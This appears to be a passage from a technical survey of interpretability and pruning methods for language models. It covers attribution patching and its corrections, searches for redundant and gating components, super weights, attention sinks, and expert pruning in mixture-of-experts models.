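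A third approach is to look for bottlenecks in the network's connections. In *The Importance of Bottlenecks in Protein Networks*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2007) ranked yeast proteins by betweenness, the number of shortest paths between other proteins that run through a given one. Biologists had long concentrated on hubs, the proteins with the most interaction partners, but a protein with few partners can still have high betweenness. If a single protein joins two groups of ten, it may have only two partners, yet all 100 paths between the groups pass through it. In networks with a direction of influence, such as those in which some proteins regulate the genes for others, betweenness predicted which proteins were essential much better than the number of partners did.

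This is the closest biological parallel to a low-salience bottleneck, with the number of partners as the salience score, but it has weaknesses as evidence. Maps of protein interactions are incomplete, and a missing link can make a protein look like the only bridge between two groups. The cell also may not use the shortest paths on the map. In *Why Do Hubs in the Yeast Protein Interaction Network Tend to Be Essential*, Zotenko, Mestre and colleagues (2008) raise a related objection. They argue that most essential hubs are essential because they belong to groups of proteins that jointly perform a vital function, not because they hold the network together.

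### When redundant parts share a source

Redundant routes can still share a bottleneck earlier in the network. By Menger's theorem, a result from graph theory, the smallest number of components whose removal cuts every path from input to output equals the largest number of paths that have no component in common. A single component can therefore be a bottleneck only if every two paths share a component. In a transformer, the count should include only the paths that carry the behaviour, because the residual stream bypasses every head.

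In the two-gate toy, the gates take separate inputs, $z_1$ and $z_2$. If an earlier component sets both inputs, it is a bottleneck even though neither gate is. Yeast has a similar pair in the proteins Msn2 and Msn4. Both switch on genes that protect the cell from stress, and cells usually cope with losing either one but not both. But a single enzyme, protein kinase A, keeps both proteins inactive when conditions are good.

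The name movers and their backups also seem to respond to the same upstream information. Wang and colleagues made GPT-2 Small prefer the wrong name by changing the output of the four S-inhibition heads. The backups were free to respond but didn't restore the right answer, presumably because the same signal misdirected them. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. So the four S-inhibition heads together are much closer to a bottleneck than the heads that write the name.

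It is less clear what normally suppresses the backups. They seem to respond to wider changes in the computation rather than directly to the name movers' output. When Gupta and colleagues blocked the output of the removed heads from reaching the backups, but left it available to the rest of the model, the backups in the Pythia models hardly responded.

It is not yet known whether the alternative sets of attention heads found in the Llama models share a source. Nam and colleagues adjusted only attention heads and left every MLP block intact, so all of the sets could depend on the same few neurons. Repeating the search with adjustable MLP blocks would help test this.

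## Faster and better searches for causally important components

Patching every component of a large model takes too much compute, so researchers usually patch only those that rank near the top on a score that takes less compute. Kramár and colleagues measured how well attribution patching works as this score in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and developed a corrected version called AtP*.

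Each method was judged by the total number of forward passes it needed. This includes the passes used to estimate importance, plus one for each component patched in ranked order until all the most important ones are found. A false positive wastes one pass, but a gate ranked 50,000th takes 50,000 passes to find. "Important" here means having a large effect under noising, so even a perfect score would miss components that have backups.

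### Recomputing saturated attention

The first repair is for queries and keys that feed a saturated softmax. It runs this softmax for real and uses the straight-line estimate only for what follows. For a query, let $\alpha_{\text{clean}}$ be the head's normal attention weights and $\alpha_{\text{patched}}$ the weights that the corrupted query produces with the clean keys. The new estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_q = (\alpha_{\text{patched}} - \alpha_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha}\bigg|_{x_{\text{clean}}}.$$

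A key can affect attention from every later position, so its estimate is the sum of this product over those positions. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

Suppose the gate in the toy network is an attention weight. Shutting the gate lowers the weight from 0.9997 to 0.0003, and the output changes by 10.05 per unit of weight. The new estimate is therefore −10.04, which is correct, while the ordinary estimate was −0.05.

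The repair corrects only the scores of queries and keys. An earlier head that changes a query is still scored with a gradient that passes through the saturated softmax. In GPT-2 Small's names circuit, the repaired score could identify the name movers' queries as important and still underrate the S-inhibition heads that write to them. A researcher would have to trace those queries back separately to find these heads.

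### Effects that cancel

The second repair, GradDrop, is for components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. It recomputes the estimate once for each of the $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. With $\hat\Delta^{(\ell)}$ for the estimate when layer $\ell$ is blocked, the score is

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat\Delta^{(\ell)}\big|.$$

In the earlier example, a component has a direct effect of −10 and an indirect effect of +10.5, and attribution patching estimates its total effect as −0.025. If the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them, blocking that layer changes the estimate to −10, blocking the component's own layer changes it to 0, and blocking any of the other ten leaves it at −0.025. The score is $(10 + 10 \times 0.025)/11 = 0.93$. This overstates the true effect of 0.5, but the component now ranks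 high enough for someone to patch it.

GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three worst misses among Pythia-12B's neurons. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, a clear sign of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for every layer. It helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because a near-exact cancellation on one prompt seldom recurs on others. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP* for a single pair of prompts, but for many prompts they recommend only the softmax repair for attention and plain attribution patching for neurons.

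### A bound on what the search missed

Neither repair guarantees that the shortlist is complete. Kramár and colleagues check it by patching random subsets of the remaining components, each included with probability $p$. For a given component, let $m_+$ be the average effect of the subsets that contain it and $m_-$ the average effect of those that don't. If effects roughly add up, $m_+ - m_-$ estimates the component's own effect, and every patched run provides data on all the remaining components.

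A t-test then gives a plausible upper limit for each effect. If the difference is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.03, the effect is below $0.02 + 2.33 \times 0.03 = 0.09$ with 99% confidence. The largest of these limits bounds the effect of anything the search has missed.

When components interact, the estimate has a bias that grows with $p$. This bias is useful for finding backups. In the toy with two interchangeable gates, corrupting the first alone lowers the output by only 0.05. But a subset that contains the first gate also contains the second with probability $p$, so

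$$m_+ - m_- = -0.05 - 10p.$$

At $p = 0.1$ the estimate is −1.05, or 21 times the gate's effect when patched alone. Patching random subsets can therefore reveal a redundant pair that single patches miss, but not a large redundant group, since a subset would include all ten gates in an interchangeable group of ten only once in ten billion tries on average.

### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang took a more general approach. They add the leading term of the error, given earlier, to the attribution-patching estimate:

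$$\hat\Delta = g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the activation, $g$ the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. $H$ itself is far too large to compute, but the product $H\delta$ is the gradient of the single number $g \cdot \delta$, which takes one more backward pass.

The ratio of the second term to the first serves as a reliability score:

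$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta|}{2\,|g\cdot\delta|}.$$

When the ratio is small, the straight line is probably a good approximation. At a ratio near 1, the curvature can double the estimate or cancel it.

If the change is large, the remaining error matters too. Zhang and Wang then split $\delta$ into $K$ equal steps and compute the gradient and curvature afresh at each one, which shrinks the bound on the error in proportion to $1/K^2$. For the toy gate, the results are:

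| Method | Estimated effect of shutting the gate |
| --- | --- |
| Attribution patching | −0.05 |
| Second-order correction, one step | −0.48 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | −9.54 |
| Real patch | −10.04 |

The one-step correction fails because the sigmoid's curvature at $z = 8$ is almost as small as its slope. But $\tilde R$ is 8, so the score still flags the gate as unreliable. Five steps work because some of them fall on the steep part of the curve.

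In real models the benefit varies widely. Zhang and Wang compared the estimates for attention heads with real patches, and averaged the error over the five heads with the largest true effects. Errors are a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
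| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The first row shows an 82% reduction, but the correction hardly helps with factual prompts, for reasons that aren't obvious. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the whole path and should approach the exact answer, but it also left an error of 41% on factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B. Something besides curvature may therefore be involved, such as a mismatch between what the estimate changes and what the patch changes.

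For example, head 4.11 in GPT-2 Small has the seventh-largest true effect on the names task, 0.77, but attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.17 and ranks the head 27th. The corrected estimate is 0.40, which raises it to 12th. Its reliability score of 1.32 would also have flagged it.

Flags are useful but imprecise. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

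Correcting heads one by one also takes more compute than measuring their true effects. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for the one-step correction and ten for the five-step version, whereas actually patching a head takes one forward pass. They describe a batched calculation that covers all heads in two backward passes, but it gives head $i$ the term $\delta_i^{\mathsf T}\sum_j H_{ij}\delta_j$, which mixes in its interactions with every other head. The batched version is fast enough for flagging heads, which a researcher can then patch directly.

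### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that fixes such as AtP* are incomplete because they address error close to the patched component, when most of it comes from the response of later layers. Their main evidence comes from neurons, where the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function $f$ and almost uncorrelated with it (0.04).

This comparison is weaker than it looks. If $z$ is the neuron's input and $a = f(z)$ its output, the chain rule gives

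$$\frac{d^2y}{dz^2} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial a}\,f''(z) + \frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial a^2}\,f'(z)^2.$$

The local part is $f''(z)$ multiplied by $\partial y/\partial a$, but Zhang and Wang's local formula leaves out $\partial y/\partial a$. They report errors above 750% when correcting with $f''(z)$. The missing factor gives the correction the wrong scale, which could explain these errors by itself.

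Their other results suggest that for neurons, most of the error arises at the neuron itself. Replacing a neuron's input with its value from the other run has the same effect on the network as replacing its output. In Pythia-410M, however, attribution patching had a median error of 35.2% with the gradient taken at the input and 4.3% with it taken at the output. The later layers are identical in both cases, so most of the error at the input must come from the activation function. Kramár and colleagues therefore measure neurons at the output.

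Zhang and Wang are right about the output of an attention head. No nonlinear function acts on it at the point of the patch, so the curvature must lie in later layers. Kramár and colleagues' diagnosis fits queries and keys, because the softmax comes immediately after them. The two papers disagree mostly because they score different components.

Zhang and Wang also compared the methods on Pythia-410M's heads, where their version of AtP* reduced the error by 34% and their own correction reduced it by 77%. But they scored head outputs, which the original softmax repair leaves unchanged, and they describe GradDrop differently than its inventors do, so we can learn little about AtP* from this result.

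### Heads that erase what earlier heads wrote

Direct logit attribution (DLA) can also overstate a component's importance. In the four-layer language model gelu-4l, later heads erase the output of head 0.2, which is in the first layer. Researchers tracked this by projecting the residual stream $x$ onto the head's output $b$ and computing $(x \cdot b)/(b \cdot b)$, which is about 1 while the output is present and 0 once it is gone. The ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer, where six attention heads together lowered it by about 0.9. When the researchers removed head 0.2's output from the value inputs of these six heads, most of the erasing stopped.

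DLA still credits head 0.2 for whatever its output favours. On the prompt "I went to university at Michigan", the head seems to help predict "State". Yet its score stays the same when its input comes from unrelated text, so it can't be responding to "Michigan". The heads that erase its output receive roughly the opposite score. Across about 30,000 predictions, head 0.2's direct contribution had a correlation of −0.72 with that of the erasing signal. Two large DLA scores of opposite sign may therefore mean only that a model used part of the stream for temporary storage.

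In Nadaf's reward models too, direct attribution gives high scores to blocks that have little effect when patched. For every quality tested, the final MLP block was among the ten largest direct contributors on at least 192 of 200 answer pairs. In Skywork, one of the two models, patching instead gave high scores to the earliest layers on a pair that tested helpfulness, and to the attention blocks of layers 9, 11 and 14 on a pair that tested correctness.

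Part of this disagreement follows from the definitions. Nadaf's attribution counts only what a block writes at the last token, but the patches replace its output at every token. Blocks that process the words of the answer can therefore have a large patching effect while contributing little at the last token.

### Searching for groups

A ranking of single components can't show how they act together. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) swapped pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 Small and found that the joint effect was often larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

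To search for larger groups, they gave each component an adjustable number $m_i$ between 0 and 1 that mixes its normal output with its output on an altered prompt. Gradient descent increases the joint effect while a penalty,

$$\lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i(1-m_i),$$

keeps the group small and pushes each $m_i$ towards 0 or 1. Partial mixing also helps with saturation. In the toy network, mixing the two values of $z$ equally puts the gate at $z = 0$, where its slope is greatest.

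Yan and colleagues measured how much a swap changed the odds of a continuation that goes against a gender stereotype. With 20% of GPT-2 Medium's heads, the results were:

| Method of choosing heads | Increase in the odds | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 1,000 random groups | 15.3% | 7 minutes |
| Highest individual effects | 20.1% | 3 minutes |
| Adding the best head one at a time | 22.4% | 6 hours |
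| Gradient search | 21.8% | 1.6 minutes |

Ranking heads individually did nearly as well as the slow search here, but it did much worse in Llama-3.2-1B. As the group grew from 10% to 40% of the heads, the effect of the top-ranked heads fell from 45% to 37%, while that of the jointly chosen heads rose from 37% to 245%. The 245% figure may be unreliable, because swapping 40% of the heads might make both continuations very unlikely, and a ratio of two tiny probabilities can change a lot.

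Adversarial ablation uses gradients to search for the combination of components whose removal does the most harm. It comes from parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler pieces and tries to explain each output with only a few of them. For the explanation to hold, removing any combination of the other pieces should leave the output nearly unchanged. Random combinations test this poorly because they rarely remove every member of a redundant group. If ten interchangeable gates each have a 50% chance of removal, all ten are removed only once in 1,024 tries on average, and the average damage is about 0.01 logits. An adversarial search is much more likely to find that removing all ten destroys the output, but it may also find combinations that do harm only because they would never occur in normal use.

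### Does the circuit belong to the task?

A component can pass every test described so far without being specific to the behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined this for six tasks, including addition, the names task and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each prompt, they selected the 10% of components with the highest gradient-based scores. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of its prompts.

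They did this for whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and again for individual neurons. The specificity gap in the last row is the extra accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit instead of another task's:

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of a typical prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 29.4 |

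Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent from prompt to prompt, but ablating one task's circuit harms other tasks about as much as that task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Neuron circuits are specific to their tasks but vary greatly from prompt to prompt. Neither kind of circuit would include a gate that matters on fewer than half of the prompts.

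The circuits depended more on the scoring method than on the task. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with a second gradient-based method, and the two methods' scores for the same prompt had a mean rank correlation of only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested whether a head's activation can carry a computation into another prompt. Ablating five heads in Qwen2.5-7B damaged answers to questions about adding and subtracting times far more than answers to other questions. Restoring the most important of these heads while the model processed the question repaired 82% of the damage. This head appears to signal which operation to carry out.

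Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition question into a subtraction question, which raised the log-probability of the addition question's answer by 1.21. An activation from a question that asked for the same operation as the target raised it by 1.34, so the first result doesn't confirm the idea. The head evidently carries something about the context in general. Another control uses a source question that has the same answer but needs a different computation. If patching from that question works equally well, the patch is moving the answer and not the operation.

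Quirke ran these tests on heads in three models and five kinds of task, and none of the heads cleanly transferred a computation. The method did detect transferable activations that earlier research had identified. However, the tests covered only about half of the model-task combinations, and a real gate could fail them if its signal makes sense only in its original context. The S-inhibition heads do pass a comparable test, since outputs that point to the other name make GPT-2 Small prefer the wrong name.

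### What predicts which features steer behaviour

Features that look alike can differ greatly in their effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that respond to the word "green" and promote similar tokens. When researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, inhibiting one of them changed the answer to "Red" and inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature feeds into features for colour codes, and inhibiting it changed the answer when they asked for the code for green.

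The difference was visible in the features' strongest connections to later features. To test whether these connections help more generally, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked the language model Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the right one's position from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so guessing averages 0.5. The score was 0.446 when Opus 4.7 was given example texts and promoted tokens, and adding the later features improved it to 0.355. The gain was modest, the test was very small, and the right feature often still did not rank first.

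Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a mathematical account of why some directions steer a model and others don't. Let $r$ be 1 for tokens that express a concept and 0 for the rest, and let $J$ be the matrix that turns a small change in the activation into a change in the logits. Moving along a direction $v$ changes the concept's total probability by the covariance of $r$ and $Jv$, weighted by the current token probabilities $p$. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

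$$\mathrm{Cov}_p(r, Jv) = \sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv).$$

The first factor, capacity, is how strongly the output responds to the direction. The second, responsiveness, depends on how likely the concept already is. If its tokens have total probability $q$, this factor is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.5 at $q = 0.5$ but 0.01 at $q = 0.0001$. The third, alignment, is whether the response favours the concept's tokens over others.

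In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and poor alignment could reverse it. At a typical activation, nearly all of the capacity lay in 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. Training linear probes only within the high-capacity directions improved steering by 17% to 118% and reduced the probes' accuracy at detecting concepts by just 3%.

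Capacity is a local slope, so, like attribution patching, it can miss effects that appear only after a large change. For example, a direction that leads to a firmly open gate has almost no capacity until the activation moves far enough to close the gate. Shafran and Geva checked that capacity predicts the effect of large changes, but they used random directions, which are unlikely to point at a particular gate.

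### Patches that create states the model never enters

Nearly all the evidence in this field depends on interventions, which can put a network into a state that no input would produce. The network's response may then reveal little about how it normally works. Setting an activation to zero clearly carries this risk, and Kramár and colleagues use only values that occur on real prompts. But those values can still be combined in ways that no prompt would produce.

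Suppose that two activations are each usually near 1 or −1 and have a correlation of 0.99. Patching one of them can produce the pair (1, −1), which almost never occurs. Mahalanobis distance detects this by measuring how far a point $x$ is from the average $\mu$ relative to the normal pattern of variation $\Sigma$:

$$d = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

With averages of 0 and variances of 1, the ordinary pair (1, 1) has a distance of 1.0, and the patched pair (1, −1) has a distance of 14.1.

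Nadaf's software includes a check of this kind, which treats an abnormal state as harmless if its effect is small and suspect if its effect is large. Some of Nadaf's own patches look suspect even without the check. On helpfulness, the average gap between the grades of a better and a worse answer is 6.4 units, and patching Skywork's first MLP block moved the grade nearly five times that far. The patch therefore probably did more than carry over the qualities of the worse answer.

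A result can still be correct when the distance is large. A test for gates has to shut a gate while everything else stays the same, which creates an unusual combination even when the gate is real. The best response is to vary the intervention. For example, Li and Subramani's conclusions held when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. An effect is weak evidence about normal operation if it appears with only one kind of replacement, or only at strengths far beyond the normal range.

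### A search procedure and its cost

These methods can be combined into one search. The compute requirements below are for the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers of 32 heads) on one pair of 20-token prompts. They are measured in forward passes, and a backward pass counts as two. The numbers of patches are only examples.

1. *Screen.* Run attribution patching from both prompts, recompute the attention weights for queries and keys, and apply GradDrop. Keep negative scores. (About 138 passes.)
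2. *Flag.* Use the batched curvature calculation to find estimates that may be unreliable. (About 10.)
3. *Patch.* Take 1,000 components from the top of the list and from the flags, and patch each in both directions, to catch both OR and AND gates. (2,000.)
4. *Bound the rest.* Patch 1,000 random subsets of the remaining components. If the bound is too high, return to step 3 with a longer list. (1,000.)
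5. *Look for backups and controllers.* Remove the confirmed components and repeat steps 1 and 2, then patch 200 new candidates in both directions. For heads that write the answer, also use their queries as targets. (About 550, plus about 150 for each new target.)
6. *Apply controls.* Test the 20 best candidates on ten other prompts, including unrelated tasks and questions that share the answer but not the computation. Check whether the patched states are abnormal. (200.)

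The total is about 3,900 passes, plus any needed for extra targets. Patching the output of every head at every position in both directions would take 40,960, and doing the same for neurons would take 18 million. Testing every pair of head outputs would take more than 200 million passes in each direction.

Most of the compute goes to steps 3 and 4, where the researcher chooses the number of patches, so the procedure remains practical for neurons. It still can't find a gate that is in the same state for both prompts. A researcher with more compute should therefore probably use it to test more varied prompts before extending the shortlist.

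## Pruning by importance score

Pruning uses importance scores to decide which components to delete, whereas the search procedure above uses them to decide which to examine. A component that scores too low is therefore permanently removed. Engineers set individual weights to zero, or remove whole attention heads, experts or layers. They usually run a small sample of text, the calibration set, through the model, score every candidate and delete the lowest-ranked ones. Retraining could repair some of the mistakes, but it is often too expensive for large models.

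### Four ways to score a weight

The simplest score is a weight's magnitude, $|w|$. It needs no data, but it ignores the size of the numbers that the weight multiplies. Wanda, a method that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, includes them. The score of the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ is

$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}|\,\|x_j\|,$$

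where $\|x_j\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of input $j$ over all calibration tokens. Wanda ranks each weight only against the others that feed the same output.

Neither score depends on what later layers do with that output. To include this, let $g$ be the gradient of the model's loss and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives. Setting weight $w_i$ to zero changes the loss by approximately

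$$\Delta L \approx -g_i w_i + \tfrac12 H_{ii} w_i^2.$$

First-order criteria score a weight $w_i$ by $|g_i w_i|$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. This is attribution patching applied to a weight. Second-order criteria use the curvature term in the Taylor expansion of the loss. Optimal Brain Damage, a 1989 method by Yann LeCun and colleagues, drops the first-order term because training brings the average gradient close to zero.

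SparseGPT, a more recent second-order method, aims to preserve each layer's output instead of the loss, and adjusts the remaining weights after each removal. Its score is

$$\frac{w_{ij}^2}{\big[(X^{\mathsf T}X + \lambda I)^{-1}\big]_{jj}},$$

where $X$ holds the layer's inputs and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. If the inputs are uncorrelated and $\lambda$ is zero, this is Wanda's score squared. If two inputs of equal size have a correlation of $\rho$, each weight's score shrinks by a factor of $1-\rho^2$, which is 0.02 at $\rho = 0.99$. The low score makes sense because the other weight can take over the work, but only if someone does adjust it.

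### One neuron, four rankings

Consider a linear neuron with three weights and a calibration set of ten tokens:

| Weight | Value | Input on tokens 1–8 | Input on token 9 | Input on token 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose that a later gate is open only on tokens 9 and 10, so that the neuron's output $y$ has no effect elsewhere. On those two tokens the loss is $\tfrac12(y-t)^2$, with targets $t$ of 2.5 and 1.8. The neuron outputs 2.3 and 2.0, so it is 0.2 too low on one token and 0.2 too high on the other. Adding up over the ten tokens gives these scores:

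| Weight | Magnitude | Wanda | First order | Second order | Actual rise in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.045 | 0.105 |
| B | 1 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If an engineer has to delete one weight, ranking by magnitude would select C, the worst choice, and ranking by Wanda would select A. The second-order score correctly selects B. The first-order score can't distinguish B from C because C's gradients on the two tokens cancel. Taking the absolute value for each token separately would prevent the cancellation.

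The second-order score succeeds only because the calibration set contains tokens 9 and 10. Without them, C would get zero on every score except magnitude.

Wanda works much better than magnitude pruning. With half of its weights removed, Llama-7B averages 46.9% accuracy on seven tasks after magnitude pruning and 54.2% after Wanda, compared with 60.0% for the intact model. The much larger Llama-2-70B averages 60.9% after magnitude pruning, 67.0% after Wanda and 67.1% intact, so Wanda can remove half of its weights with almost no loss of accuracy on these tasks.

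### Super weights

Removing a single weight can badly damage a model, though only a few weights have this effect. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight of Llama-7B to zero and compared the damage with that from removing 7,000 of the model's other largest weights, some of them larger than this one. They measured the model's average accuracy on seven tasks and its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

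| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without the 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |

Yu and colleagues call such a weight a super weight. Most of the models they examined have three or fewer, and none has more than six. All the super weights they found are in the matrix that an MLP block uses to write to the residual stream, usually in an early layer. Removing Llama-7B's super weight changes its completion of "Summer is hot. Winter is" from "cold", with a probability of 81%, to "the", with a probability of 9%.

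Magnitude pruning normally keeps super weights because they are outliers. Wanda should rank them higher still, because their inputs are also exceptionally large. The experiment shows that magnitude is a poor guide to which of the largest weights matter. Relying on magnitude is more dangerous in quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits and often clips the largest ones. Yu and colleagues found that simple rounding worked much better when they clipped the other outliers but preserved the super weight.

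Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal in five models with published super weights, and all five broke down. In five other models they removed the two largest weights, which had no measurable effect. This test can't support their conclusion that the phenomenon isn't universal, because the largest weights may not be the super weights. One of the apparently unaffected models was Llama-3.2-1B. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, had already found four weights in that model whose removal makes it produce repetitive, uninformative text.

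Su and colleagues used Yu and colleagues' search method, which looks for spikes in activations. If output $j$ of the matrix is enormous on some token, and one input $k$ is enormous on the same token, then

$$y_j = \sum_m w_{jm} x_m \approx w_{jk} x_k,$$

and $w_{jk}$ is the suspect. One forward pass on one prompt is enough to find it.

Weights with this kind of influence aren't necessarily convenient for controlling a network. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights of OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, its accuracy on four-choice questions fell from 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy to 64%.

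### From one weight to attention sinks

The spike that a super weight creates is a massive activation. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun et al. found that a very few activations are up to 100,000 times larger than others and that their values hardly depend on the input. These activations concentrate attention on the tokens where they occur. Such a token, typically the first in the text, is called an attention sink.

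Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how one leads to the other, mainly in Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers transform it in the same way in every prompt. This turns its vector towards a direction that an early MLP block amplifies roughly quadratically. The block then writes values in the thousands to a few coordinates of the residual stream.
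2. Later blocks add far smaller amounts, so the spike persists until one of the last blocks cancels it.
3. Before each attention layer, normalisation divides the vector by its length, which the spike dominates. The result is nearly the same vector whatever the token was.
4. The token's attention keys are therefore nearly constant, and many heads learn queries that match them.

Step 3 has a strong effect. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, all about 1 in size, so that its length is 64 and normalisation leaves it unchanged. If one coordinate rises to 1,000, the length becomes about 1,002. After normalisation the spike is 63.9 and every other coordinate is 0.064, so the token's own content has shrunk by a factor of about 16. The spike does this by increasing the number that normalisation divides by, as the entropy neurons in GPT-2 do.

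An attention head can use a sink to keep its output small. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head that finds no useful token still has to attend somewhere. The sink's value vector is small, so a head that puts 95% of its attention there writes very little. Losing the sink would then disturb many heads at once, which may be why a single weight matters so much. But this isn't the whole explanation, because when Yu and colleagues removed the super weight and restored the massive activation, Llama-7B recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy.

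The dependence on massive activations is also a product of design. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different forms of normalisation. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are:

| Design | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
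| A bounded function of each coordinate instead of normalisation | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

Sinks can therefore form without massive activations. Giving each attention head a gate controlled by the current token's content eliminated the sinks too, with little effect on perplexity. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), massive activations don't form in models with explicit trainable bias terms for attention. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) held the three largest coordinates at normal values in three existing models, GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, and found that whether sinks depend on massive activations varies with the architecture.

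### Routers and experts

Many recent language models contain gates by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP block is replaced by a set of smaller ones, the experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get one score per expert, keeps the top $k$, and turns their scores into weights $g_i$ with a softmax. If $f_i$ is the output of expert $i$, the block outputs

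$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} g_i f_i.$$

Routers have far fewer weights than the experts they control. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, so its routers have $2{,}048 \times 128 \times 48 \approx 12.6$ million weights. Its experts have about 29 billion, roughly 2,300 times as many.

The model computes only the chosen experts for each token but has to store them all, so engineers prune experts to save memory. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, show that most of the common scores are versions of one formula:

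$$S_j = \frac{1}{N_j^{\,b}} \sum_{t} g_{j,t}^{\alpha}\, \|f_{j,t}\|^{\beta}.$$

The sum runs over the $N_j$ calibration tokens that the router sends to expert $j$. When $b$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are all 0, the score is the number of those tokens, called the routing frequency. When all three are 1, the score is REAP, which averages the size of what the expert adds to the output across those tokens.

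Deleting an expert also changes routing, because the router has to send that expert's tokens elsewhere. If an engineer removed half of Qwen3's experts at random, all eight experts originally chosen for a token would remain only 0.3% of the time. According to *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026), usually some of the chosen experts remain and substitutes replace the others. *Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression* (2026) confirms that this partial overlap is most common, and concludes that correcting the router alone seldom repairs all of the damage.

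### Super experts

Su and colleagues found that a few experts produce the massive activations in mixture-of-experts models. They call an expert a super expert if its largest output value is in the top 0.5% of all experts, is more than a tenth of the highest value in the model, and occurs in a layer where massive activations form. They then made each model skip its super experts:

| Model | Super experts | Average score, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
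| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning mode | 3 of 6,144 | 69.4 → 4.0 | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 → 1.8 | 3.33 → 5.18 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 → 43.9 | 6.31 → 10.75 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 → 49.4 | 3.84 → 6.23 |

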